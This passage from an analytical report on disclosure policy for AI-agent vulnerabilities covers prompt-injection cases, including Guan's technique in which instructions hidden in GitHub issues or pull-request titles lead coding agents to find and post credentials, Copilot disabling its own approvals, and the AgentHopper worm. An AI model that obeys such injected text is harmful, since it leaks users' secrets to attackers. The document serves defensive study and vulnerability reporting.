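Rehberger's Windsurf post shows that researchers can address much of Bargury's concern without this risk. Readers can watch a video of the agent leaking a file and learn which feature allowed the leak, but the text that triggered it stays private. A few people may doubt the video, but that seems a minor drawback, since anyone with a serious reason to check could ask Rehberger or try to build the attack.

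Bargury and Thacker disagree less than their titles suggest. Bargury accepts that vendors make risky choices by mistake, and says that disclosures should concern the agent's architecture rather than a specific prompt. Copilot's ability to switch off its own approvals is a flaw in its architecture, so he would presumably have wanted Microsoft to be told about it privately. Thacker would probably not count a new wording of an old attack as a separate bug. Their dispute is about new wordings that use an attack route the vendor already knows about and has left open. Bargury is right that reporting that route privately again protects nobody, but users need to know about the route more than the wording.

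### Vendors: the user accepted the risk

Vendors have a different reason for closing these reports, which four companies in Piao's study wrote into their policies. Its premises are usually implicit:

1. An agent is useful because it can read strangers' text and act, and the vendor can't remove all the danger without removing the usefulness.
2. The vendor has warned users about the danger and given them some way to limit it.
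3. The user decided to go ahead.

On this view, a successful attack is an unfortunate result of the user's choice, and the product has no defect.

Rehberger had encountered this argument before the August series. In October 2024, he showed that a web page could get Claude's Computer Use feature, which operates a computer by itself, to download and run malware. Anthropic closed his report as Informative because its disclaimer already covered the risk. In August 2025, he successfully used the same attack on OpenHands, another agent.

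GitHub gave a similar answer when the security firm Tenable showed that an injection could enter Copilot Chat through a file's name. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, GitHub won't release a fix because it believes that Workspace Trust should prevent the attack. Workspace Trust is a feature of the code editor that asks programmers whether they trust a project.

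The argument is sound in some cases. If a programmer turns off every approval after a clear warning and the agent then runs a bad command, the vendor has a good defence. People want powerful tools, and a vendor that blocked everything an attacker might abuse would have few useful features left to sell. Anthropic's disclaimer may well have been fair to people trying an experimental feature on a spare machine.

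Users can't accept a risk they don't understand. A programmer may know that the agent sometimes follows a stranger's instructions and rely on it to ask before doing anything dangerous. That programmer has not accepted the risk that a supposedly harmless command will leak passwords, or that the agent will turn off the approval step. Fishbein calls the approval step "the security boundary" for this reason. A general warning about prompt injection doesn't cover a flaw in the safeguard meant to contain it.

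Default settings also matter. Google fixed a flaw in its Gemini command-line agent in July 2025, four weeks after the security firm Tracebit reported it. In a statement quoted by SC Media, Google emphasised that users could run the agent in a sandbox, and that those who chose not to would see a permanent red warning. Tracebit pointed out that running without a sandbox was the default. Users who never changed the setting had hardly chosen to take the risk, even though they had seen a warning.

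Approval prompts don't settle the matter either, because they only work if users read them. The Stack reports that GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin tested several models and could still reliably trick the most resistant one, so he considers the user's attention essential. A user who approves a hundred harmless commands in a morning will probably not read the next one closely.

Clicking "accept" can also put other people at risk. A programmer's computer may hold an employer's passwords and customers' data. Rehberger ended the series with AgentHopper, a demonstration virus that used coding agents to copy itself from one project to another. Programmers who later opened an infected project could be attacked because someone they didn't know had accepted the risk.

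Anthropic has since moved away from the broadest version of the argument. When Rehberger reported that an injection could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker, the company first called this a model safety issue and told users to "monitor Claude while using the feature". It later confirmed that such data theft was in scope, according to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*.

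### Whether anyone can fully mitigate prompt injection

All three positions assume that prompt injection has no complete fix. In the NCSC's comparison with SQL injection, dated 8 December 2025, one of the agency's technical directors, who consulted Rehberger, judged that there was "a good chance" this is true, but did not prove it mathematically. Researchers are still trying to detect injections and to train models to give less weight to instructions in data.

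The author, named only as David C, describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check whose request it is carrying out, but a language model cannot reliably make that check. The NCSC warns buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection and, like Bargury, is wary of blocking known phrases.

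Its main advice, to limit what the system can do, is closer to Thacker's. David C likes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model reads something from another party, its privileges drop to that party's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email would be unable to open private files or send mail until the email's text was no longer in its context.

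This rule would have stopped most of the attacks in the August series, but it would also prevent coding agents from doing much of their work. Programmers use these agents largely on code that other people wrote, and an agent with a stranger's privileges couldn't edit the project or run its tests. A vendor could relax the rule by letting the agent work inside an isolated copy of the project, with no passwords and no internet access. Programmers would then lose some conveniences, such as having the agent download a missing software package by itself.

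The NCSC's guidance gives vendors only limited support on accepted risk. The agency accepts that some risk will remain and that someone has to own it, but notes that even experienced web developers don't understand prompt injection well. It is therefore doubtful that a disclaimer is enough for vendors' customers. If a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, the NCSC suggests that a language model may be the wrong technology. It also recommends logging what the model reads and does, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed ones can reveal the attack.

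David C fears that if developers ignore this, companies will suffer a wave of breaches as they add language models to most of their software, as they did with SQL injection. Those attacks became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after companies had built databases into most websites without protecting them. Safer defaults became common only after about a decade of break-ins.

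## One technique against three coding agents, and proposals for shared reporting

Rehberger reported similar flaws to many vendors in 2025 and got very different answers. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published a more controlled comparison, *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026). He used one technique against coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, and all three companies paid him. None of them issued a CVE identifier or a security advisory, so customers were unlikely to hear about the problem from the vendor.

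### From a comment to a stolen credential

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a site where programmers store code and work on it together. On a public project, strangers can usually leave comments, report a problem (an "issue") or propose a change to the code (a "pull request"). Many projects use GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs when someone does one of these things. Some of those jobs now start an AI agent. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks proposed changes for security flaws.

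The agent runs in the same environment as the project's credentials, such as the key that the owner uses to pay for the AI model. An attacker writes instructions into an issue, a comment or the title of a pull request. The agent has to read that text to do its job. It follows the instructions, finds the credentials and posts them on GitHub, where the attacker collects them. Because the attacker doesn't need a server, Guan gave the technique a name that puns on "command and control", the term for the servers that criminals use to direct hijacked computers.

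This attack works like Finding C, but through a code project instead of a mailbox. Anthropic's and Google's agents can start automatically, which makes the attack zero-click. GitHub's Copilot agent starts when someone on the project assigns it an issue, but the attacker can hide the instructions so that this person sees only a harmless request.

The attack is less dangerous under GitHub Actions' default setting, which withholds a project's credentials from jobs started by a pull request from a stranger's copy of the code. Guan acknowledges this but says some projects override the default, though he doesn't estimate how many. The default is also less relevant to Google's agent, which he attacked through an issue and its comments.

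### What the vendors did

The following table combines Guan's post with a news report for The Register, Lyons (2026), *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*.

| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | Copilot agent |
| Reported | October 2025 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Severity given | CVSS 9.4 (Critical), raised from 9.3 | Not stated | First closed as Informative; no later rating stated |
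| Reward | $100, in November 2025 | $1,337 | $500, in March 2026 |
| Fix | Blocked one command that the attack used | Not stated | "Exploring ways to further restrict" the exposure |
| Public notice | Warning in the documentation | No advisory | No advisory |

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* also reports that there were no advisories or CVE identifiers. The press accounts all start from Guan's research, so this isn't independent confirmation. But Lyons questioned all three companies before publishing, and none answered, though they could have pointed to an advisory if they had one.

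Anthropic did at least warn users in its documentation that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and that they should use it only on trusted pull requests. It also told them they could require a project member's approval before an outsider's contribution starts a job. This advice is clear and useful, but the limitation is odd for a tool that reviews code for security, since code from strangers most needs review. The tool still makes sense for a company whose changes all come from its own employees.

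The rewards don't match the severity scores. Anthropic scored the flaw slightly higher than Microsoft scored EchoLeak, but paid the least of the three vendors. Google's $1,337 equals the reward for medium impact and medium probability in its older abuse rules. But 1337 is hacker slang for "elite" and Google likes the number, so the match doesn't prove that the panel used those rules. Under the rules Google announced in October 2025, reporting a flaw that leaks sensitive data can earn up to $10,000 even in the lowest tier of products.

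GitHub's response changed the most. It first closed the report as Informative, saying this was a known issue that posed no significant risk and that its staff couldn't reproduce the attack. Guan then reverse-engineered the product's code and showed that GitHub had built a filter to keep credentials away from the commands the agent runs. GitHub reopened the report and paid him $500 "as a thank you", but still described the problem as an architectural limitation it had already identified.

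Guan's second argument worked because it was about what GitHub had intended. A vendor can call a behaviour expected no matter how many credentials a researcher steals, but this is harder if the vendor has built a defence to prevent it. Guan also did a lot of work for $500, and many researchers would have given up when the report was closed. The attack would be rated Important under Microsoft's severity table, because the attacker takes another user's data after the victim does something. But GitHub receives reports through HackerOne instead of Microsoft's portal, and may not apply that table.

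### Who can issue a CVE identifier

The CVE Program, which runs the catalogue, authorizes other organizations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), to issue identifiers. They include vendors, open-source projects, research groups, coordinators and bug bounty companies. Each CNA has a published scope, and the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) gives the CNA with the most appropriate scope the first chance to assign an identifier. That CNA is often the vendor, so a vendor that doubts a finding may also be the first to decide whether it gets an identifier.

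The vendor can't veto a CVE assignment. *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024) records a comment that the CVE Program has no way to block one. If one CNA declines, another will probably issue the identifier, and the vendor can then dispute it. MITRE, a US non-profit, acts as a CNA of last resort, typically when the vendor has no CNA or when someone has successfully disputed a CNA's decision. MITRE also describes 2026 as a year of "substantial challenges" for everyone who handles vulnerability data, largely because of what AI can now do, so it may not be a quick alternative.

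A vendor can also lose its first chance to assign an identifier by setting restrictive terms. A CNA has to offer a way to request identifiers that doesn't restrict assigning them or publishing the records. If a vendor accepted requests only through a bounty program that required researchers to keep quiet, a researcher could probably go straight to another CNA.

Guan could therefore have tried to get identifiers elsewhere, and neither his post nor Lyons' report mentions whether he did. But a system that depends on the finder's persistence will miss many flaws, particularly when the finder has already been paid and has other bugs to look for.

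Vulnerabilities in hosted services and AI products are both eligible for CVE IDs. CVE Board members described assignment as technology neutral, giving cloud services and AI as examples, in *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, an episode of the We Speak CVE podcast. Records for hosted services can carry a tag marking them as such, and EchoLeak's does.

The CVE Program is also testing a role for leading AI companies as finders. Under its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, they could issue identifiers for the vulnerabilities their research uncovers. It could be awkward if a company assigns identifiers to flaws its models find in other people's software but not to flaws in its own agents.

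### Whether these flaws qualified

The current CVE rules took effect on 25 August 2026, months after Guan published, and don't apply retroactively to existing assignments. They can't be used to show that a vendor broke the rules in force at the time, but they are a good guide to how a CNA should treat a similar report today.

The program defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A weakness that lets someone steal credentials clearly meets that definition, but it is less obvious whether a particular product is at fault.

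Anthropic's best argument is about configuration, since CNAs shouldn't count a well-documented change that an authorized user makes to a default setting as a vulnerability. If a project's owner overrode GitHub's default and gave credentials to jobs that strangers could start, the owner arguably created the exposure. But Anthropic updated its security warning only after Guan's report, and it gave the flaw a Critical score on a scale meant for vulnerabilities. When a vendor decides that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should normally agree, so Anthropic's score is strong evidence against its argument.

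GitHub could instead rely on the rule that CNAs shouldn't treat getting past an "inherently imperfect" defence as a vulnerability. One example is a scanner that recognises credentials by their usual form, since attackers will always find some disguise it misses. But the rule has an exception for a specific flaw in how the vendor built the defence. GitHub's credential filter covered some of the agent's running programs and left the credentials readable in others, which looks much more like a fixable mistake than an unavoidable limit of filtering.

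Google's reasons aren't public, so there is nothing to test against the rules.

None of the arguments depends on prompt injection being ineligible for a CVE identifier. The vendors can hardly claim that it is ineligible, because the address-lookup flaw in Claude Code got an identifier in 2025, as did the GitHub Copilot flaw that Willison lists as CVE-2025-53773.

Even if all three companies had issued identifiers, the flaws would have had three separate records. The program tells CNAs to consider whether flaws can be fixed independently, and Google can repair its agent without Anthropic's help. This is a sensible way to track repairs, but it leaves the shared technique without an identifier of its own. A developer who read Anthropic's record might not realise that their own product had the same problem.

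### A category for the weakness

A companion catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), partly fills this gap by numbering types of mistake rather than individual flaws. CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", covers products that build a prompt from outside text in a way that leaves the model unable to tell that text from the developer's instructions. Claude Code Security Review is an example, because it inserted the title of a pull request directly into the prompt. If CWE-1427 had been listed in all three records, a search for it would have found them all.

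The category's name follows the pattern of the CWE entry for SQL injection, which doesn't quite fit, given the NCSC's doubts that developers can ever reliably neutralize text for a language model. Thacker would also object that the category identifies the injection and not the control that would have stopped the theft. Two agents' records could both list CWE-1427 even though one agent needs fewer tools and the other needs its credentials moved. The category is useful for finding related flaws, but developers would need a second entry or a clear description in the record to know what to repair.

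Better labels would also make these flaws easier to count. Longpre and colleagues, whose reporting system FLARE-AI is the main proposed remedy for cases like this one, wrote in 2026 that the catalogue held only two CVEs related to machine learning. EchoLeak and the coding-agent flaws of 2025 already add up to more than two. A search for CWE-1427 would give a better count, but it would miss flaws that never got a CVE record.

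### Who loses without an identifier

Guan told Lyons that he knew some customers had pinned a vulnerable version. Pinning a tool means specifying the exact version a project should use, so that the tool doesn't change without warning. This is a sensible precaution that also protects the project if someone tampers with a later release. But a pinned tool doesn't receive fixes automatically. The customer has to learn about the flaw from an advisory, or from a scanner that compares the versions in use with public records. Without a record, the scanner can't flag the flaw, so some of the more careful customers are harmed most.

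Customers would have gained very little from upgrading alone, because Anthropic blocked one command and Guan points out that another does the same job. Besides telling customers to upgrade, a useful advisory would have told them to give the agent only the tools it needs, keep credentials out of jobs that strangers can start, and replace any credentials that might have leaked. The last step matters because the attacker can restore an innocent title and delete the agent's comment, leaving few visible signs of the theft.

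The Copilot agent is different because GitHub can fix it on its own servers. But its customers still need to hear about the attack so they can follow Guan's advice to check the issues they have already assigned to the agent for hidden text.

Delayed disclosure also hurts developers of similar products. Guan expects the technique to work on other agents that combine outsiders' text with tools and credentials, including those that read chat messages, support tickets and email. Anthropic received his report in October 2025, but the public learned of it about six months later. Until then, companies building such agents had no record of it to learn from. Attackers could also have learned from a record, which is a fair reason to withhold the details for a while but a weaker reason to withhold a general warning, especially since Anthropic had put one in its own documentation by November.

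Guan dealt with part of this himself by testing two more companies' agents and reporting to each of them. He couldn't test everybody's.

### The 2025 proposal

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by more than 30 AI researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT, proposes a more systematic approach to reporting AI flaws. According to MIT News, the paper proposes three main measures. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form, large AI companies would provide the infrastructure for outsiders to submit reports, and a shared system would pass the reports between providers.

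The standard form comes with good-faith rules for the researchers who use it, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). In return, companies would permit outsiders to probe their models, as the MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* explains.

That permission matters because even well-meaning researchers can face legal risk when they look for flaws. In the United States, the Copyright Office has granted only limited exemptions for research on protected systems. The usual remedy is a safe harbor, a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Each company can promise this only for itself, so a researcher who tests one technique on three companies' products needs three promises, which may have different conditions.

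Some of the same researchers had already tried a reporting process at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024. According to Longpre and colleagues, participants received documents that set out the model's purpose and the scope of the exercise, and then had to submit statistically valid reports. An independent panel settled disputes. For prompt injection, statistical reports would help with attacks that work only some of the time, and a panel would ensure that the company doesn't make the final decision on reports about its own product. If GitHub's first answer had gone to such a panel, Guan might not have needed to take the product apart.

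A permanent service would be harder to organise than a conference, though, because somebody would have to pay the panel and the vendors would have to agree to accept its decisions.

### Twelve ways to report a flaw

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is an attempt to build the shared system. Its designers began by comparing 12 existing systems. Four were forms run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the others came from security coordinators, AI incident databases, Mozilla's AI bug bounty program, and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries.

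The forms ask for very different amounts of information. These are some of the examples in the comparison:

| Form | Products covered | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI program | Google's | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
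| MITRE's AI incident form | Any | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Reporters told the designers that long forms would discourage them, while the people who receive reports wanted more detail. But some forms leave out information that triage staff clearly need. Most ask only for the model's name, although the same model can behave differently in a chatbot, a programming interface and another company's product. Only Google and CERT/CC ask whether the flaw is already public, which a vendor would want to know before deciding how fast to act.

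The comparison found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. If a technique works on a dozen products, the finder has to fill in a dozen forms. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that this could take a day or more. That is a lot of work for someone who may get nothing for most of those reports, so a finder who reports to only one vendor isn't being especially irresponsible.

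### What FLARE-AI asks and where a report goes

The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept the report, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine whether the system treats the report as an incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, and which questions follow.

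The reporter then identifies the product, describes the flaw and selects its effects. Optional fields cover the steps needed to reproduce it, statistical evidence, plans for publication and an identifier for the conversation. A reporter who doesn't know which model a product uses can choose "unknown". This helps when the seller doesn't disclose the model, but the system then can't determine which developer to notify.

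All three findings would be within scope, including Finding B, the summary that omits a heater's safety recall. Reporters estimate the harm to individuals and to society separately on the form. This suits Finding B because the omission might matter little to most shoppers who see the summary but still cause several fires among a million of them. Vendors would not have to act on an accepted report. Microsoft, for example, could receive a completed form and still treat the summary as a content issue with no severity rating.

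When a reporter completes the form, FLARE-AI creates a file that both people and software can read. The system suggests recipients based on the products and the type of flaw, and the reporter chooses among them. Recipients can include several developers, coordinators such as CERT/CC, and public incident databases. FLARE-AI is designed to convert the report into each recipient's format, including the information needed for a CVE record. Reporters can also download the file and send it themselves.

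With Comment and Control, this would have saved Guan some typing, but the biggest failure came later, when all three vendors paid for his reports but issued no advisory. FLARE-AI could have helped if he had also sent a copy to CERT/CC, a coordinator that could have pressed the vendors for identifiers or warned makers of similar agents. It would have helped less in finding those makers, because it suggests recipients based on the products the reporter names, and Guan could name only the ones he knew about.

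### How much anyone has used it

The designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025. In some sessions, security researchers used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found. The designers changed the form after the researchers complained about confusing terms, missing "unknown" options and having no space to explain uploaded files. This is decent evidence that people can complete the form, but not that it leads vendors to fix flaws faster or researchers to report more of them. Longpre and colleagues list both questions as future work.

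The public version, released in the summer of 2026, is a demonstration. Zhu and colleagues say that it delivers reports to only a few organizations that have agreed to receive them. For other organizations, it gives the reporter a file and a list of suggested recipients. The system is meant to send one report to everyone affected, but that is still mostly a plan. The designers say they are working with developers and coordinators to make it possible.

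About a month after the release, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026) that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. Gleave runs the research group FAR.AI, so he has an interest in better reporting channels. Even so, the complaint suggests that FLARE-AI had not yet solved the problem for the people it was meant to help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, which is more hopeful than Google's worry about an endless supply of them. Both views could be right if companies can fix each jailbreak but new ones keep appearing.

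### Cost, secrecy and willingness

FLARE-AI saves reporters time, partly by giving vendors more work. If 100 researchers each send a report to 12 companies, triage staff have to assess 1,200 submissions. Many will concern products that the reporter never tested, and others will repeat an attack with slightly different wording. Researchers who tried the form raised this problem and suggested software that detects reports with similar meanings. That could help if the software also compared attack routes, so that it didn't merge reports that need separate fixes.

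Smaller companies may struggle more with shared reporting. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that large organizations can more easily connect the reports to their own systems. A company with one part-time security engineer might get as many reports as Google and have to read them all by hand. But more than a third of the vendors in Piao's study had no reporting channel at all, and an unwelcome email may be better for them than never hearing about the flaw.

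The second objection is that sending sensitive details to more recipients makes a leak more likely. A report that explains how to steal credentials from three agents would help an attacker. FLARE-AI doesn't keep reports centrally by default, so there is no single store to steal. Its design also calls for giving developers the full technical details and incident databases only public information. These measures reduce the risk but can't eliminate it, because FLARE-AI can't control what recipients do with a report.

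Sharing also makes it harder to decide when to publish. If one company fixes its agent in a week and another needs four months, the first may want to warn its customers while the second is still exposed. It could probably tell them to restrict the agent's access to credentials safely, but attackers could use a full account of the attack against the slower company's customers.

Bargury's objection to private reports, made on his blog mbgsec, also applies here. If 12 vendors each privately block the same prompt, they could falsely reassure 12 sets of customers. The objection is weaker for Comment and Control, because the vendors could do more than block Guan's wording.

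The hardest problem is getting vendors to take part. A company would like to hear about flaws in competitors' products that might affect its own, but it has little commercial reason to tell competitors about the flaws in its products. FLARE-AI partly avoids this problem by having the researcher share the information, so the companies only have to read what they receive. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI advised on the design, which suggests they are at least willing to consider it.

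Bounty rules could discourage shared reporting. Under confidentiality terms like those in OpenAI's older rules, a researcher who sent the same report to a competitor might forfeit the reward. Guan earned a total of $1,937 from the three companies. Other researchers could lose much more, particularly if a single account takeover can earn tens of thousands of dollars. Vendors could state in their rules that researchers may privately tell other affected companies and recognised coordinators without losing their reward.

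## The shorter disclosure deadlines announced in November 2026

Two major finders of vulnerabilities announced shorter disclosure deadlines in November 2026, Google's Project Zero on the 13th and Anthropic on the 16th. Both argued that AI models have made it riskier to keep a bug secret while the vendor works on a fix. The shorter deadlines leave less time to share one report among a dozen vendors.

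### Anthropic's new terms

Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for vulnerabilities in other people's software, mostly open-source projects. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for high and critical findings, and to 45 for all others. The new deadlines apply to vulnerabilities that Anthropic reports on or after 1 January 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the deadline remains seven days.

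Once a patch is available, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing the full technical details. If a project's maintainers don't answer a report, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. It will agree on a separate timeline for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard.

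The policy covers flaws that Claude finds in other parties' software. Reports that outside researchers make to Anthropic come under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, so a researcher who finds a prompt injection in Claude can't rely on the 30-day deadline. It would be awkward, though, for Anthropic to apply that deadline to others and argue that it is too short for its own products.

### Project Zero's schedule

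Since 2021, Project Zero had given vendors 90 days to release a patch. If they met the deadline, it waited another 30 days before publishing so that users could install the update. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaces this with a single publication date, now 90 days after the report, whether or not a fix exists. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. A separate Google policy sets a seven-day deadline for bugs under active exploitation.

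The first step brings publication forward for bugs patched late in the 90 days, but can delay it for bugs patched early. In an example from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor patches a bug on day 47 and Project Zero publishes on day 77. Under the new rule, it publishes on day 90 unless the vendor asks for an earlier date. For a bug patched on day 83, publication moves from day 113 to day 90.

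The following table shows when full details would normally come out under each policy.

| | Vendor patches on day 20 | Vendor has no patch by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, high or critical, from January 2027 | Day 50 | Day 30 |
| Project Zero, from November 2026 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, from February 2027 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Project Zero, from January 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 |

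Anthropic still keeps a vulnerability's details secret for longer if the vendor patches it quickly. Project Zero has stopped doing so because it thinks the details mostly don't stay secret once a patch is out. Attackers can use a language model to compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what the patch fixed. Silvanovich calls zero time between patch and exploit "a reasonable, though imperfect, model" of how attackers behave. The disagreement is about the attackers who don't fit that model. A 30-day wait gives some protection against those who can't yet analyze patches this way, but there will be fewer of them as the tools spread.

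### Whether severity should set the deadline

Project Zero gives every bug the same deadline. It argues that severity affects how much harm a bug can do, but not how likely attackers are to find it. A vendor may reasonably decide not to fix a minor information leak, but attackers can still find it.

The expected harm from keeping a bug secret depends on the chance that an attacker finds it multiplied by the damage they could then do. Greater severity increases that damage, but it also increases the harm from publishing before a patch exists. Whether a severe bug should have a shorter deadline therefore depends on whether the vendor is likely to fix it in time.

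The better argument for a single deadline is that software can apply it automatically, without the team having to argue with vendors about severity ratings. Silvanovich says the team wants this automation and now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year. Project Zero also loses little by ignoring severity, because it only files bugs with a substantial security impact.

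Anthropic reports a wider range of bugs, including some rated low, so it has more reason to distinguish between them. If maintainers can't fix everything within 30 days, a longer deadline for minor bugs lets them work on the serious ones first.

The obvious risk is disagreement about the rating. On Anthropic's public dashboard, a finding can have up to three severity assessments, from Claude, an outside security firm and the project's maintainers. Under its March 2026 policy, Anthropic would generally defer to the maintainers. If it still does, a maintainer could gain 15 days by calling a high-severity bug medium, though few people would bother for such a small gain. A score of 6.5 would have given EchoLeak a 45-day deadline, while either of its published scores, 7.5 and 9.3, would have given it 30 days.

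### How likely a second finder is

Anthropic and Project Zero agree that someone else is now more likely to find the same bug independently. If that person is an attacker, keeping the bug secret leaves users exposed.

Independent rediscovery was fairly common even before the current AI tools. TechSpot's *Over 95% of the 1,600 vulnerabilities discovered by Google's Project Zero* describes a study of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, 15% to 20% of which were found independently by at least two parties within a year. For Android, 14% of the bugs were found again within 60 days and 20% within 90 days. A 60-day deadline instead of a 90-day one would therefore have avoided about six rediscoveries per 100 Android bugs, if the fixes had also arrived by then. These counts don't include discoveries that attackers kept secret.

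There is some evidence that the rate has since risen:

- ITPro quotes Anthropic as seeing "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" as models improve, though the quotation gives no figure.
- The security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports that another firm, Wiz, independently found that flaw and a second one.
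- Google receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. It probably receives many more reports overall, so the chance that any one bug has a second finder may have risen much less.
- On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, language models went from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

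Attackers are evidently using such tools too. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Google's threat analysts reported an exposed server with software built to research vulnerabilities and turn them into attacks. It is therefore very plausible that keeping vulnerabilities secret for long has become more dangerous. But none of these figures measures how often an attacker finds a bug during a 30-day or a 90-day wait, so they support shorter deadlines without showing that 30 days is the right length.

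### What vendors and maintainers object to

Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports the most bugs. They worried mainly that a sudden change would reveal unfixed bugs to attackers while vendors were still learning to work faster, so Project Zero is shortening the deadline in stages. They also feared that a tight deadline would make them fix bugs found by Project Zero before more severe ones found by others. A vendor with no hope of meeting the deadline might also stop trying.

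Open-source maintainers are in a harder position because many are volunteers. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted in ITPro that they would eventually "burn out and give up". Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had fixed every bug Project Zero reported to them in 2026 in less than 30 days, except one that took 31.

That is a good answer for Project Zero, whose reports are well documented, but it is less reassuring for Anthropic, which sends far more reports. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629 of the findings, or about 12%. Anthropic sent many of the reports recently, so more patches will surely follow. But a project with a queue of reports can't handle each one as if it were the only one.

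Maintainers also have to deal with reports that turn out to be wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* says that he had analysed 34 of them and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's dashboard, outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. The two results aren't directly comparable. Curl is one project, and Anthropic's percentage includes real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix because they fall outside what their project tries to defend against. It also excludes findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an outside review.

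Anthropic has tried to reduce the burden. It will include a patch or mitigation where it can, and it gave maintainers another 30 days for serious bugs that had already passed the old deadline. The new deadlines don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, which projects have to sign up for. The most useful protection may be Anthropic's statement in March that it wouldn't send a project large numbers of findings without first trying to agree on a manageable pace. A project can handle three reports a month with 30-day deadlines more easily than 45 at once with 90-day deadlines.

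The shorter deadline also affects the companies that install the patches. From 2028, if a vendor releases a patch 29 days after Project Zero's report, its customers have one day to install it before the details are published. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* that monthly patching is now slower than disclosure.

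Some flaws affect so many products that even a fast vendor can't protect everyone within 30 days. The response to the PHP flaws took two months. OpenAI has since proposed a process in which maintainers first build and test a fix, then give some distributors and hosting companies early notice, involve governments and gradually tell more organizations before the patch comes out. It has asked for advice on how long this should take. Finishing the process becomes urgent if someone else finds the flaw, but each organization told early could leak it.

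### Google's automatic publication of rewarded reports

Google will also start automatically publishing bounty reports that researchers submit from 1 December 2026 and that earn at least $10,000. Reports will appear no sooner than 30 days after the fix and seven days after Google has issued the reward and notified the researcher, so the policy doesn't put pressure on Google to fix vulnerabilities faster. Reports from special events or grants are exempt because they might involve unreleased products. Researchers can stay anonymous and propose edits before publication. Google expects the first reports to appear in early 2027.

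The announcement applies to the "Google & Alphabet VRP" and doesn't mention the separate reward program for AI products that Google opened in 2025. Read literally, it does not cover reports to the AI program. Even if Google includes them, only the AI program's two best-paid categories, rogue actions and data exfiltration, reach $10,000 before bonuses. The Comment and Control report about Google's coding agent earned $1,337, so it would not have qualified.

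The 30 days start with the fix, so Google can leave a flaw open for a year without publishing anything. The policy also doesn't cover reports that Google declines to fix, such as FireTail's report of hidden characters in calendar invitations. It will probably produce a valuable record of serious bugs that Google fixed, but readers won't learn much from it about the risks Google decided to accept.

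### Three weaknesses in Claude, one of them fixed

Few prompt injections will come under Anthropic's or Project Zero's deadlines directly. The CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard are for conventional bugs, mostly memory errors with a few SQL injections. But other finders copied the 90-day deadline and may well copy the shorter ones, so it matters whether 30 days is a sensible deadline for vulnerabilities in an AI assistant.

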